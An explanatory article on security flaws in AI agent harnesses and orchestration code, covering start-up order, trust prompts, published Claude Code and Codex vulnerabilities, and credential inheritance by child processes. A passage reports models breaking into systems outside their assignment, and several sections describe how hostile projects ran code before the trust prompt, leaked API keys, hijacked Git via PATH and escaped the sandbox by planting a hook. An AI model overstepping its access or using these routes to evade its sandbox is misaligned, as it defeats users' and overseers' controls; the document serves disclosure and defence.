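# Security of the orchestration layer in multi-agent AI systems

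## The software around an agent and the state it keeps

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that share a task. For example, one agent might plan a change to a program while several others write and test it. An AI agent consists of a large language model and the software that runs it. The model produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or updating a database. The orchestration layer is everything in the system that starts, schedules, connects and authorises the agents. Much of it is ordinary code, but part of it may be a model.

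The security of this layer is separate from the behaviour of the agents. An agent can do exactly what its user wanted and still cause damage because the software around it loaded a security policy too late, gave a program the wrong credentials, or relied on a revoked permission. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can finish a run with a correct and harmless answer after opening files it had no right to open. Most safety benchmarks score only the final answer or state, so they count that run as a success.

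### The parts of the system

A language model on its own receives text and returns text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or send a message. The harness is the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, enforces permissions and records what happened. Claude Code and Codex are well-known harnesses for programming.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's basic operation as a loop. At step k, the harness sends the model M a context c_k, which is all the text the model will see on that call, and receives a response r_k = M(c_k). If r_k contains a tool call (the name of a tool and its arguments), the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next context, c_(k+1). Otherwise, r_k is the final answer.

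Authors disagree about where the harness ends. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, found no settled definition and proposed one with eight components, including the sandbox, the permission rules and the records of what the agent did. Their definition excludes the model's weights and whatever the agent is working on, such as the program it is editing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model and all execution, memory and message routing to the harness. Gertler and colleagues think the division is less sharp, since developers train models to work with particular harnesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word more narrowly, for only the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. The wide sense suits a discussion of security better, because a flaw in a permission check or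 a log can do as much harm as a flaw in the loop.

The harness has a large effect on how a model performs, and safety measurements can change with it. In one coding test that Gertler and colleagues cite, the same model solved one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold in a production harness, compared with its research set-up. That comparison covers a single evaluation, and it also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context).

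People often confuse the sandbox with the permission rules. A sandbox is a restricted place where an agent's commands run, with limits on files, network and processes. Permission rules determine which actions the agent may take inside those limits without asking a person. Gertler and colleagues stress that the two fail separately. A process in a sound sandbox can still delete working files without authority, and a strict approval rule can't stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Written instructions are weaker than either. A line in a project's notes that forbids changes to the main branch is only text in the model's context, and nothing enforces it unless the harness has a separate check.

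A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes MCP as a standard for how applications expose tools, data sources and other context to agents. The server may run on another company's machine, with its own credentials.

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrating agent is a model that splits a task, delegates the parts to other agents (its workers) and combines their results. Orchestration code is the ordinary program that carries out the delegation. It starts the worker processes, gives them tools and credentials, passes messages and stops workers that hang. A persuasive sentence in a document can change an orchestrating agent's plan, but it doesn't affect orchestration code, such as a scheduler, in this way.

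Liu and colleagues define the harness of a multi-agent system by its agents, their tools, the resources those tools reach, a permission policy, an information-flow policy and a coordination protocol. The permission policy sets which tools and resources each agent may use. The information-flow policy limits what information agents may pass to each other, and the coordination protocol governs how they delegate work, confirm actions and verify results. In their tests of ten harness configurations on 210 tasks, most violations involved access to resources or the transfer of information between agents.

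The table gives the usual reach of each part, though installations differ.

| Part | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The context of the current call | Nothing directly; it outputs text, including tool calls |
| Harness | Configuration, policy, session history and often the user's credentials | The model's context, the session's record, and often anything the user's own account can change |
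| Commands in the sandbox | Files and settings that the harness places there, and any network addresses it permits | Files and processes inside the sandbox |
| Tool server | The arguments of each call, its own credentials and the service behind it | Whatever its credentials allow in that service |
| Orchestrating agent | The user's request and the workers' results | The workers' instructions and, through tool calls, how many workers run |
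| Orchestration code | The task queue, the status of each agent and the credentials it hands out | Which agents run, and with which tools, credentials and settings |

The harness and the orchestration code have the broadest access, so much of both belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system's security guarantees to hold.

### Session state and platform state

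A session is one run of an agent. Session state is what that run holds, such as the conversation history, the working files and any permission that the user granted earlier and the harness stored. Platform state is what is true outside any one run, such as whether a credential is still valid, what the organisation's policy allows today and what a shared database contains. Both are working definitions, not established terms.

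*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction but divides state slightly differently. Local state consists of the files and running processes inside the sandbox. Remote state belongs to an outside service, and the agent can see and change it only through that service's interface. A running container (an isolated environment that often serves as the sandbox) is local state in this scheme but platform state under the definitions above, because it can outlive the session that started it.

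Restoring an agent's local state leaves its remote state unchanged, and vice versa. If a user rewinds a conversation to an earlier point, for example, the database keeps every update the agent has made since then. Guo and colleagues compared nine approaches to saving and recovering an agent's state. None kept local and remote state fully consistent, though two did so partly.

### One request from start to finish

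In this example, a user asks a small system with one orchestrating agent and two workers to merge duplicate customer records in a shared database and write a report of the changes. Guo and colleagues use a similar task as an example. The word "Gap" marks each point where session state and platform state can become inconsistent.

1. Start-up. The user launches the harness in a project folder. The harness receives its environment variables, which are named settings that a program gets from whatever started it, and opens a new session record.

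2. Policy and configuration. The harness reads its settings, connects to the tool server for the database and prepares a sandbox. Deployed harnesses typically keep separate settings for the user, the project and the organisation, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), so the effective policy depends on several sources. Gap: the session now holds a copy of the policy, and an administrator can change the original at any time.

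3. First model call. The harness assembles a context from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request. It sends this to the orchestrating agent's model.

4. Delegation. The model's response calls for two workers, one to merge records and one to write the report. Orchestration code starts both and gives each its instructions, tools and credentials. Gap: if an administrator later withdraws one of those credentials, the worker still holds its copy and may continue as if it were valid.

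5. Tool call. The first worker reads a batch of records through the tool server, and its model then outputs a call to merge two of them. Gap: an employee may edit either record after the worker has read it.

6. Permission check. Before the tool runs, the harness may apply policy rules, validate the arguments or ask a person, to take the options in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). The design of Lin and colleagues checks privileges first and brings in a second model, which costs more, only for doubtful calls that pass. Gap: the check is valid for the moment at which it ran. If a person takes ten minutes to approve the merge, the records and the worker's rights may both have changed.

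7. Side effect. The tool server merges the two records. Platform state has changed, and the session does not yet contain any trace of it.

8. Log entry. The harness appends the call and its result to the session's record and adds the result to the worker's context. Gap: if the harness crashes just before this step, or the network drops the tool server's reply, the database contains a merge that is missing from the record. A worker that tries again may then apply the change twice.

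9. Result. The first worker returns a summary, the second worker writes the report from it, and the orchestrating agent combines the two into an answer for the user. Gap: the report describes the database as the first worker last saw it.

Steps 5 to 8 repeat for every pair of duplicates, so a long job passes through the same gaps hundreds of times.

### Races, stale checks and wrong order

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that the program does not control. MITRE's *CWE-362*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, explains race conditions through two properties that code needs while it uses a shared resource. Exclusivity means that nothing else can modify the resource until the code has finished. Atomicity means that no other process can carry out the same steps on the resource at the same time. In the entry's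 example, a bank account holds 100, and transfers of 80 and 1 start almost together. Both read the balance as 100. The first writes a new balance of 20 and the second then writes 99, although the account should hold 19. Two workers that edit the same file can lose work in the same way.

A stale check happens when a program acts on the result of a check after the thing it checked has changed. Security engineers call this TOCTOU, for time-of-check to time-of-use, and MITRE's *CWE-367* classes it as a kind of race condition. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same flaw in agents' tool calls, where the state an agent saw while planning may have changed by the time its action takes effect. Some of these changes are harmless. In the paper's example, an agent plans to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. The plan stays safe if a routine audit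 update changes the snapshot's record, but becomes unsafe if the snapshot then fails validation.

A program can perform the right steps in the wrong order. This error occurs on every run and doesn't depend on a second process or unlucky timing. In one example from MITRE's *CWE-696*, a function reads a file into memory before checking whether the user is allowed to see it. The function still refuses unauthorised users, so a test that checks only the output would pass.

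These faults are older than language models. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the stale check to operating-system security studies from 1976 and 1978. Bishop and Dilger examined Unix programs that run with administrator privileges on behalf of ordinary users. Such a program would check a file by name and then open it by name, but by then the name could refer to a different file. Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, listed 224 pairs of Linux file operations that could produce the flaw. They also found 20 public security advisories about it from 2000 to 2004, 11 of which involved an attacker gaining full administrator rights.

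Wei and Pu also measured how much protection a short gap gives. In rpm, a program that installs software packages, the gap took up less than 5% of the running time, yet on average 85% of attacks succeeded, partly because rpm gave up the processor to other programs during the gap. In the text editor vi, the gap could take up most of the time spent saving a large file, but only 4% of attacks on 2 MB files succeeded. The length of a gap is therefore a poor guide to the risk. For agents, the gap is rarely short, since it can include a model call or a wait for a person's approval.

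### Accidents and attacks

The same fault may lose work by accident, or someone may trigger it on purpose. According to Bishop and Dilger, an attack is possible only if the program leaves an interval between checking an object and using it, and someone untrusted can alter the object during that interval. An accident needs only the interval and a colleague or second agent who happens to make a change at the wrong moment. MITRE similarly distinguishes trusted interfering code, which is part of the same product, from untrusted code that an attacker can write. Two workers that overwrite each other's merges are an example of trusted code interfering.

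A lock that closes the interval prevents both accidental collisions and deliberate attacks. Without the lock, a collision that ordinary use produces once in ten thousand runs may go unnoticed for years, but an attacker can repeat the attempt until the timing works.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in a web page, a tool's output or other material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. It can make a trusted worker interfere with the system, using any permission that worker holds, even if the harness has no timing fault.

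## Start-up order and code that runs before protections are active

When a harness launches, none of its protections are active yet. It has to load the policy, prepare the sandbox and ask whether the user trusts the folder, and it does much other work in the same few seconds. If that other work uses a hostile file before the protections are active, the attack can succeed even though every protection is present and correct. The fault is in the order of the steps, so the attacker doesn't need precise timing to exploit it.

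Most of the public evidence comes from Claude Code, whose start-up several security firms have examined, but other harnesses have similar parts. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses. Eight supported MCP, and Codex had copied word for word Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (commands that run automatically at set points).

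### From launch to the first model call

A coding agent typically goes through the following steps, though products differ in the order.

1. Managed policy. The harness loads rules from the organisation's administrator. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user can unset project instructions, permission rules and the sandbox, but not managed policy. That holds only if ordinary users can't write the policy file. On Windows, Claude Code before version 2.1.75 loaded the file from a folder that any user could create, according to stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, a list of published flaws. One user of a shared computer could therefore set the policy for everyone else on it.

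2. Sandbox. The harness prepares the sandbox, which in Claude Code confines shell commands that the model requests. Hooks and local tool servers run outside it, with the user's own privileges.

3. Trust prompt. The harness asks whether the user trusts the folder, whose files may have come from a stranger.

4. Project configuration. The harness reads settings stored in the folder itself. This gives every member of a team the same set-up, but anyone who can add files to the project can also change its settings.

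5. Hooks. The harness registers these commands and runs any that belong to the start of a session. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, counted 27 events in Claude Code that can trigger a hook, five of which take part in permission decisions. A hook can therefore be a protection, such as a company's rule that blocks changes to production files, or a way for a stranger's command to run.

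6. Tool servers. A local tool server is an ordinary program, and the harness launches it with whatever command the configuration gives. The program starts running before the model has called any of its tools.

7. First model call. The harness sends a context to the model's provider, together with a credential that identifies the user's account.

### The ordering rule

A safe start-up follows one rule: every protection must be active before any step that uses input it is meant to guard against. Let G(p) be the inputs that protection p guards against and I(s) the inputs that step s uses. Write p ≺ s if p is active before s begins. The rule is then:

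if G(p) ∩ I(s) ≠ ∅, then p ≺ s.

The rule sets only a partial order, since it fixes the sequence of some pairs of start-up steps and leaves others free. A harness may load the user's colour theme before or after the trust prompt, because the theme comes from the user's own files, but it must not load the project's hooks before the prompt.

A trust prompt becomes active only when the user answers it, so it protects nothing while it is on the screen. The inputs of a step, I(s), also include everything that other programs read on the harness's behalf. If the harness runs Git, the program that most developers use to track versions of their code, then I(s) includes Git's configuration files, even if the harness never opens them itself.

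Suppose a developer downloads a project whose settings define a local tool server and approve it in advance. The table shows two possible start-ups.

| Step | Unsafe order | Safe order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load managed policy | Load managed policy |
| 2 | Read project configuration | Prepare the sandbox |
| 3 | Start the tool servers it approves | Show the trust prompt and wait for the answer |
| 4 | Show the trust prompt | After a yes, read project configuration and discard what the policy forbids |
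| 5 | Prepare the sandbox | Register hooks |
| 6 | Register hooks | Start tool servers |
| 7 | Make the first model call | Make the first model call |

In the unsafe order, the stranger's program starts at step 3 with access to everything the developer's account can reach. Even if the developer answers no at step 4, the program is already running. In the safe order, answering no ends the start-up before the harness has read any of the project's settings. Steps 5 and 6 can run in either order unless one of the hooks inspects the tool servers as they start.

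The permission system can't make up for a bad start-up order, because it checks the tool calls that a model requests, while the harness launches hooks and tool servers itself. Liu, Zhao and colleagues observe that a diagram of Claude Code's permission checks shows which checks a request passes through, but not when each one becomes active. They describe a start-up that loads extensions, then shows the trust prompt, then enforces permissions. That sequence fits the versions in which researchers found the flaws below, but the paper analyses the source code of version 2.1.88, which came after the fixes for the two flaws the paper cites as evidence.

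### Code that ran before the user accepted

Claude Code normally asked before launching tool servers defined by a project, but the project's own settings file could approve them in advance. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, tested this for the security company Check Point. Their test server, which only opened a calculator, started as soon as they ran Claude Code, before they had answered the trust prompt. GitLab's advisory for this flaw is *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) (a CVE number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue). Anthropic fixed the flaw 19 days after the report by making tool servers wait for the user's approval, whatever the project's settings contain.

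Donenfeld and Vanunu also found an attack that required no project code. A project's settings could change the internet address to which Claude Code sent its model calls, and Claude Code made several calls before the user had answered the trust prompt. Each call carried the user's API key, the credential for their Anthropic account, so a hostile project could send the key to an attacker's server. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the severity as medium, but Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key gave access to files that a whole team had stored in a shared workspace. Anthropic's fix holds back all such calls until the user accepts the folder.

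Other flaws came from programs that the harness ran to get information about its environment. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a flaw involving Yarn, a package manager for JavaScript projects. Claude Code ran Yarn to get its version number before showing the trust prompt. Yarn first read the project's configuration, which could make it run code from the project. An earlier advisory on stack.watch's list, CVE-2025-59828, describes nearly the same flaw, and Claude Code 1.0.39 fixed both.

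In one of several flaws involving Git, Claude Code built a shell command at start-up that included the email address from the project's Git settings, so a crafted address could make the shell run other commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) describes this flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.105 by no longer running commands built from untrusted settings.

A later investigation showed how hard it is to find every such case. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry logged the files that Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust prompt. One command was a routine Git status check, which lists changed files. A project's Git configuration can name a helper program for Git to run during this check. The command therefore looked harmless in Claude Code's source, even though the project's configuration could change what it did.

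This flaw had already appeared in code editors. An attacker could use the same Git command to bypass the trust prompts in Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891) and JetBrains' editors before 2021.3.1 (CVE-2022-24346). Nizry works for Sonar, which had written about these earlier cases.

Claude Code version 2.0.34 stopped checking Git's status before the prompt. But in version 2.0.50, Nizry found five other Git commands that still ran too early, one of which could start a signature-checking program specified by the project. Two project settings also took effect too early, hooks and the setting that names a script for obtaining the API key. Anthropic fixed these faults in version 2.0.71 and had patched every issue Nizry described by 16 December 2025.

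GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a version of Claude Code that read the permission mode from a project's settings before deciding whether to ask the user to trust the project. A project could suppress the trust prompt by selecting a mode that skipped most permission checks.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes the second, which involved Git worktrees. These are extra working copies of a project, and Claude Code can give each subagent its own so that they don't edit the same files. A small file in the worktree points to the project's shared Git data. Claude Code used that file to determine whether the user already trusted the folder, but didn't check the file's contents. A hostile project could therefore point to a folder the user had trusted, if the attacker knew or guessed its location.

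Reordering the start-up steps cannot fix a harness that uses a project's files to decide whether to show the trust prompt. The prompt guards against those files, so it must be active before any step that uses them, but the decision to show it has to come first. The harness has to base that decision on information from outside the project, or verify what the project supplies.

The next table gives the published details for five of the flaws. CVSS is a severity scale from 0 to 10, and scores from versions 3.1 and 4.0 are not directly comparable.

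| Flaw | What happened too early | Affected versions | Severity | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Project's tool servers started | Before 1.0.111 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) | 3 October 2025 | GitLab |
| CVE-2025-65099 | Yarn loaded project configuration | Before 1.0.39 | 9.8 (CVSS 3.1) | 19 November 2025 | GitLab |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Model calls carried the API key to an address set by the project | Before 2.0.65 | 5.3 (CVSS 4.0) | 21 January 2026 | NVD |
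| CVE-2026-33068 | Project settings suppressed the prompt | Before 2.1.53 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) | 19 March 2026 | GitLab |
| CVE-2026-40068 | An unchecked project file counted as proof of trust | 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) | 24 April 2026 | GitLab |

The Yarn flaw probably wasn't the most dangerous, even though it has the highest score. Its rating differs from that of CVE-2025-59536 only in whether an attack needs a user to take part. CVE-2025-59536 is rated as needing this and the Yarn flaw is not, although in both cases someone had to start Claude Code in a hostile folder.

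Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* discusses three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, of code running before the user had trusted the project. Each time, Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before parsing or executing project configuration. This is sounder than blocking dangerous settings one by one, because it also covers settings that nobody has yet thought to abuse. But the protection arrived in pieces, with versions 1.0.111, 2.0.65, 2.0.71 and 2.1.53 each correcting a different case in which Claude Code used project settings too early. Anthropic now advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine as suspiciously as a request from the internet.

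### Code that runs as soon as the user accepts

Deferring project configuration protects a user who answers no, but if the user answers yes, the project's code may start before they have typed a request.

For their first finding, Donenfeld and Vanunu placed a hook in a test project, started Claude Code and accepted the folder. The hook ran immediately. People often group this finding with the pre-trust flaws, although the hook ran after the folder was accepted. Donenfeld and Vanunu had expected a second prompt before any command ran, because the first said that Claude Code might execute files with the user's permission. Anthropic treated the unclear wording as a security flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) rates its severity 8.8 and lists all versions before 1.0.87 as affected. The fix was a clearer warning, and accepted hooks continued to run.

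Codex went further and separated trust in a project from trust in its hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) traces the change through three versions:

- Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects.
- Version 0.129.0 began to compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of each hook's definition, and skipped the hook until the user had reviewed that exact definition. Hooks from managed configuration were exempt.
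- Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up.

If someone later changes a hook's definition, the hash no longer matches and Codex prompts the user again. But the hash doesn't cover the contents of a script that the definition calls, so an attacker could change the script without triggering another prompt.

Datadog's researchers then looked for ways to run code without a hook. In Codex, a trusted project could define a local tool server, which started as soon as the project opened. Codex didn't apply its hook review to the server. In Claude Code, a project could set environment variables, which the harness passes to the programs it starts. The researchers used this to change the list of folders that the system searches for programs, so Claude Code's automatic Git commands ran a program from the project instead of the real Git. Neither test needed a response from the model or an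 approved shell command.

Attackers already exploit this stage. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust hostile projects. Visual Studio Code then ran a task defined in the project. In another case, three malicious software packages installed hooks that Claude Code ran whenever the developer reopened an affected project.

*TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, compared Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI and found the same behaviour in all four. Each could start a project's tool servers as soon as the user accepted the folder, and each preselected "yes", so the user only had to press Enter. In its prompt, Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, while Cursor CLI warned about them without listing them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only whether the user trusted the folder.

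Many teams run Claude Code unattended in continuous integration, where a server automatically tests each proposed change to a program. No terminal is open there, so the trust prompt never appears, and Anthropic's official GitHub integration enables the project's tool servers automatically. Adversa AI ran this set-up on a test project with a planted secret. Seconds after the job began, a tool server had sent the machine's environment variables, including the secret, to an outside address. Multi-agent systems face a similar problem whenever orchestration code starts a worker in a new folder with nobody present to answer a trust prompt.

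### Does accepting a folder amount to informed consent?

Adversa AI reported the tool-server behaviour to Anthropic, which declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic considers the trust prompt the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration. By that standard, CVE-2025-59536 crossed the boundary because the code ran before the user accepted the prompt, but the same code running after acceptance would not.

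This position has some merit because it gives researchers and developers a clear test for what counts as a flaw. It also matches how programmers work, since many already install software packages from strangers several times a week, as Anthropic points out. Developers who open a project usually intend to run it eventually, and its tests can contain hostile code as easily as its tool servers can. But the comparison is imperfect, because when the agent runs the tests, the command passes through the permission system and may run in the sandbox, while a local tool server avoids both.

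Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that a project's tool servers could execute code and offered to open the project with them disabled. Version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, asks whether the user created or trusts the project and explains that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". It doesn't mention that a separate program may start immediately and read any file the user can, including passwords and keys stored outside the folder.

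Anthropic's own record gives this objection some support. In 2025 it classed a prompt as flawed because users might not realise that accepting it allowed files to run without further confirmation. The current prompt differs in that it mentions execution, but a user could easily make the same mistake. Claude Code also gives a stronger warning for a different setting. If a project's settings would turn off most permission prompts, it shows a red warning with refusal preselected. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system, and that the extra warning is an added layer of defence for one of them. That may explain the design, but the user still isn't told that a tool server is about to start.

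Clearer wording would help only those who read it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. That figure covers requests for individual actions during a session, not the trust prompt, which asks about a whole folder. The high approval rate could also mean that most requests were reasonable. But a developer who opens many projects a week may also come to accept folders out of habit, and the preselected yes makes that easier.

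A user who accepts a folder knowingly takes some risk, but their consent is hard to call informed when the prompt doesn't include the fact that programs will start or how much they can access. Even Gemini CLI's list has limits, because the project's author names the servers and can give a hostile one a harmless-sounding name. The case for consent is weakest in automated testing, where whoever set up the job may have agreed to run the agent on every proposed change but could not have inspected changes that didn't yet exist.

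Adversa AI's main proposal is to stop a project from approving its own tool servers. Approval would have to come from the user's settings, an administrator's policy or an option given at launch. Each team member would have to opt in once, a small inconvenience, but the protection wouldn't depend on anyone reading a prompt carefully. Other routes of attack would stay open, including the environment variables in Datadog's test of Claude Code. Datadog Security Labs therefore recommends opening unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials. This is less convenient than Adversa AI's proposal, but it limits the damage from routes that nobody has found yet.

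### Protections that miss what appears later

A protection can start on time and still fail if it covers only the files that exist at that moment. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026) describes such a case in Claude Code's Linux sandbox. The sandbox let commands write to the folder that holds a project's settings but was supposed to make the settings files read-only. It always protected the personal settings file, but it protected the main project settings file only if that file existed at start-up.

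Hostile code in the sandbox could therefore create the missing file and put a hook in it. When the user next restarted Claude Code, it read the new file and ran the hook outside the sandbox. The trust prompt offers little help because the user has already accepted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2, and NVD published the entry on 6 February 2026. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25725* lists scores of 10.0 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.7 under CVSS 4.0.

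The sandbox was active before the hostile command, but the ordering rule's G(p) was too small. It included the settings files that existed at launch but not one that could be created later. A harness can avoid the problem by making the whole settings folder read-only, or by creating an empty settings file and protecting it before the first command runs. The folder also needs protection from commands the agent is permitted to run. Two other flaws on stack.watch's list, CVE-2026-25722 and CVE-2026-25723, allowed writes to it because Claude Code misjudged what certain shell commands would do.

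Network rules can also take effect too late. Suppose a harness starts a container with ordinary internet access and then runs a script inside it to block all but a few addresses. Until the script finishes, any program in the container can contact any address. Development containers make this more likely because their settings, which are stored with the project, can name commands to run when the container is created or started. If one of those commands installs packages before the script finishes, code from those packages runs with no network limits. The container may still look correctly restricted when someone inspects it later.

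The safer design starts the container with no network access and opens the permitted connections once the rules are in place. If the script is delayed or crashes, the project can't download its packages, and someone will notice. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands likewise denies network access by default.

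## What a child process inherits from the harness

A program that the harness starts is called a child process. It normally gets a copy of the harness's environment variables, including any it doesn't need. If one of those variables holds an API key, the child can read it.

### How the environment passes from parent to child

Every process has its own environment variables. A parent can define a new set for each child, but by default most programming languages copy all of the parent's. After that, changes to one process's variables don't affect the other's. Claude Code, for example, gives each child the identifier of the current session. When the user clears the conversation, shell commands and hooks get the new identifier, but according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, a tool server keeps the one it started with. It also keeps any credentials it received.

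Developers put keys in environment variables to keep them out of source code. A harness often gets its model key this way, and a developer's terminal may hold a dozen other credentials for cloud accounts and databases. Child processes inherit copies of these credentials. The harness starts a shell, the shell runs the project's tests, and the tests start other programs, each with the same keys. If orchestration code launches ten workers, this happens in each of them.

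Every shell command in Codex could originally read the key that Codex used to reach its models, as OpenAI explained when it added controls. Even a command that isn't hostile can expose the key. For example, a test that prints its environment when it crashes will include the key in its output, which the harness adds to the model's context.

### Three ways to limit what the child gets

A scrubbed environment is one from which the harness has removed secrets and unsafe settings before the child starts. The harness can take its own environment variables and remove those named on a denylist, or keep only those named on an allowlist. It can also ignore its own variables and write a new set, choosing both the names and the values.

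A denylist lets through any secret that isn't on it. An allowlist or a fresh environment can leave out a useful setting, but a fresh environment also protects against hostile values, while an allowlist only filters variables by name. For example, an allowlist that includes PATH, the list of folders searched for programs, would pass on the altered value from Datadog's test, in which a project changed PATH.

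Suppose a developer works behind a company proxy, a server that relays and logs outgoing requests. The proxy decrypts traffic to inspect it, so programs need the company's certificate to accept its connections. The denylist in the table removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The allowlist keeps only PATH, HOME and LANG. The fresh environment contains PATH, the proxy address and the certificate path, with values set by an administrator.

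| Variable | Denylist | Allowlist | Fresh environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPENAI_API_KEY (model key) | Doesn't reach the child | Doesn't reach the child | Doesn't reach the child |
| NIMBUS_LOGIN (token for a cloud account) | Leaks, because the name matches nothing on the list | Doesn't reach the child; commands that need the account fail | Same as allowlist |
| PATH | Passes through, even if a project has changed it | Same as denylist | Has a known value; programs in other folders may be missing |
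| HTTPS_PROXY (proxy address) | Passes through | Missing; programs may connect directly and avoid the log | Has the administrator's value |
| SSL_CERT_FILE (certificate path) | Passes through | Missing; any connection through the proxy fails | Has the administrator's value |
| NO_COLOR (plain text output) | Passes through | Missing; output may contain colour codes | Same as allowlist |

Adding the proxy address and certificate path to the allowlist would restore both network settings. When both are missing, the problem can go unnoticed because programs connect directly, ordinary certificates work, and the company's log stays empty. If only the certificate path were missing, connections would fail and the developer would look for the cause.

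Filtering by name also misses secrets embedded in values. A proxy address can include a username and password, which both the denylist and an allowlist extended to cover HTTPS_PROXY would pass to the child process.

### Current mechanisms and their defaults

In Claude Code, the user turns on scrubbing by setting CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB to 1. Claude Code then removes Anthropic credentials, cloud-provider credentials and anything else it recognises as a credential from the environments of shell commands, hooks and local tool servers. It also removes credentials embedded in package registry addresses, which a filter on variable names would miss. The main process keeps its keys so that it can still call the model. A child process would still inherit NIMBUS_LOGIN if Claude Code did not recognise it as a credential.

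Anthropic's GitHub integration turns the switch on automatically when a project lets people without write access trigger the agent. Those people are the most likely to plant a prompt injection. But an agent in a developer's own session can also encounter one on any web page it reads, and in that case the developer has to know about the switch and turn it on.

A settings file can replace a variable's value or make it empty, but Anthropic notes that it can't remove the variable.

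Codex has a more detailed mechanism, a group of settings called shell_environment_policy. The user first chooses what to inherit: everything, a small core such as PATH and HOME, or nothing. Codex then removes excluded names, adds any values the user has set explicitly, and applies the allowlist if there is one. If E now stands for the inherited set, the child receives:

((E − D) ∪ S) ∩ A.

Because the allowlist is applied last, it can delete a value that the user set on purpose. An example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* appears to do this. It sets MY_FLAG but allowlists only PATH and HOME, so MY_FLAG would never reach the child. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, a guide for users, describes the opposite order, in which explicit values always survive.

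Codex's defaults have become less strict. The first version passed on only the core variables and filtered out any whose names contained KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. In August 2025 an OpenAI engineer changed the default to the full environment, calling the old one "too clever" (Bolin, 2025). Bolin reasoned that users could control the environment when they launched Codex. They can leave out a cloud token that Codex doesn't need, but not a model key that Codex reads from the same environment.

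The name filter was meant to catch such keys, and OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* still listed it as on by default in May 2026. By September, OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of the same page, listed it as off by default. The sample setting on that page turns the filter on, but users who omit that line don't get the protection. With these newer defaults, a shell command in Codex can read every key in the user's environment.

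By default, Codex passes fewer environment variables to tool servers than to shell commands. cmwen's *Codex CLI MCP Environment Variables* describes how Codex builds a fresh environment for each tool server, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists two settings for adding variables to it by name. It is odd that shell commands receive more, because the model writes them, perhaps after reading a hostile document, while the user chooses the command that starts a tool server.

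### Secrets outside the environment

Scrubbing the environment removes one copy of a secret, but the child process can often find another on disk. Many projects keep credentials in .env files, and cloud tools save logins in the user's home folder. Any tool call the agent is allowed to make can reach a plain-text secret in the workspace, according to course slides from UT Austin. Claude Code and Codex both support rules that deny access to .env files, but these are separate from the environment settings, so a user has to configure both. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, such a rule in Codex applies even in a folder the agent is otherwise allowed to write to.

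The harness also creates its own files. By default, Codex saves the user's shell environment to a file at the start of a session and reloads it for later commands. Vaughan reported in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (July 2026) that Codex left only two variables, both folder names, out of this file and wrote the rest to disk in plain text, including keys that the environment policy would have removed. Tighter file permissions keep out other users of the computer, but not the agent or its tool servers, which run under the same account. A user had proposed a patch that would apply a list of credential names to the file as well.

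Conversation records cause a similar problem. Vaughan cites research by the security company Netwrix in which Claude Code's transcripts preserved the contents of .env files the agent had read. Anthropic provides a setting that stops Claude Code from writing transcripts, but the user then can't resume the session.

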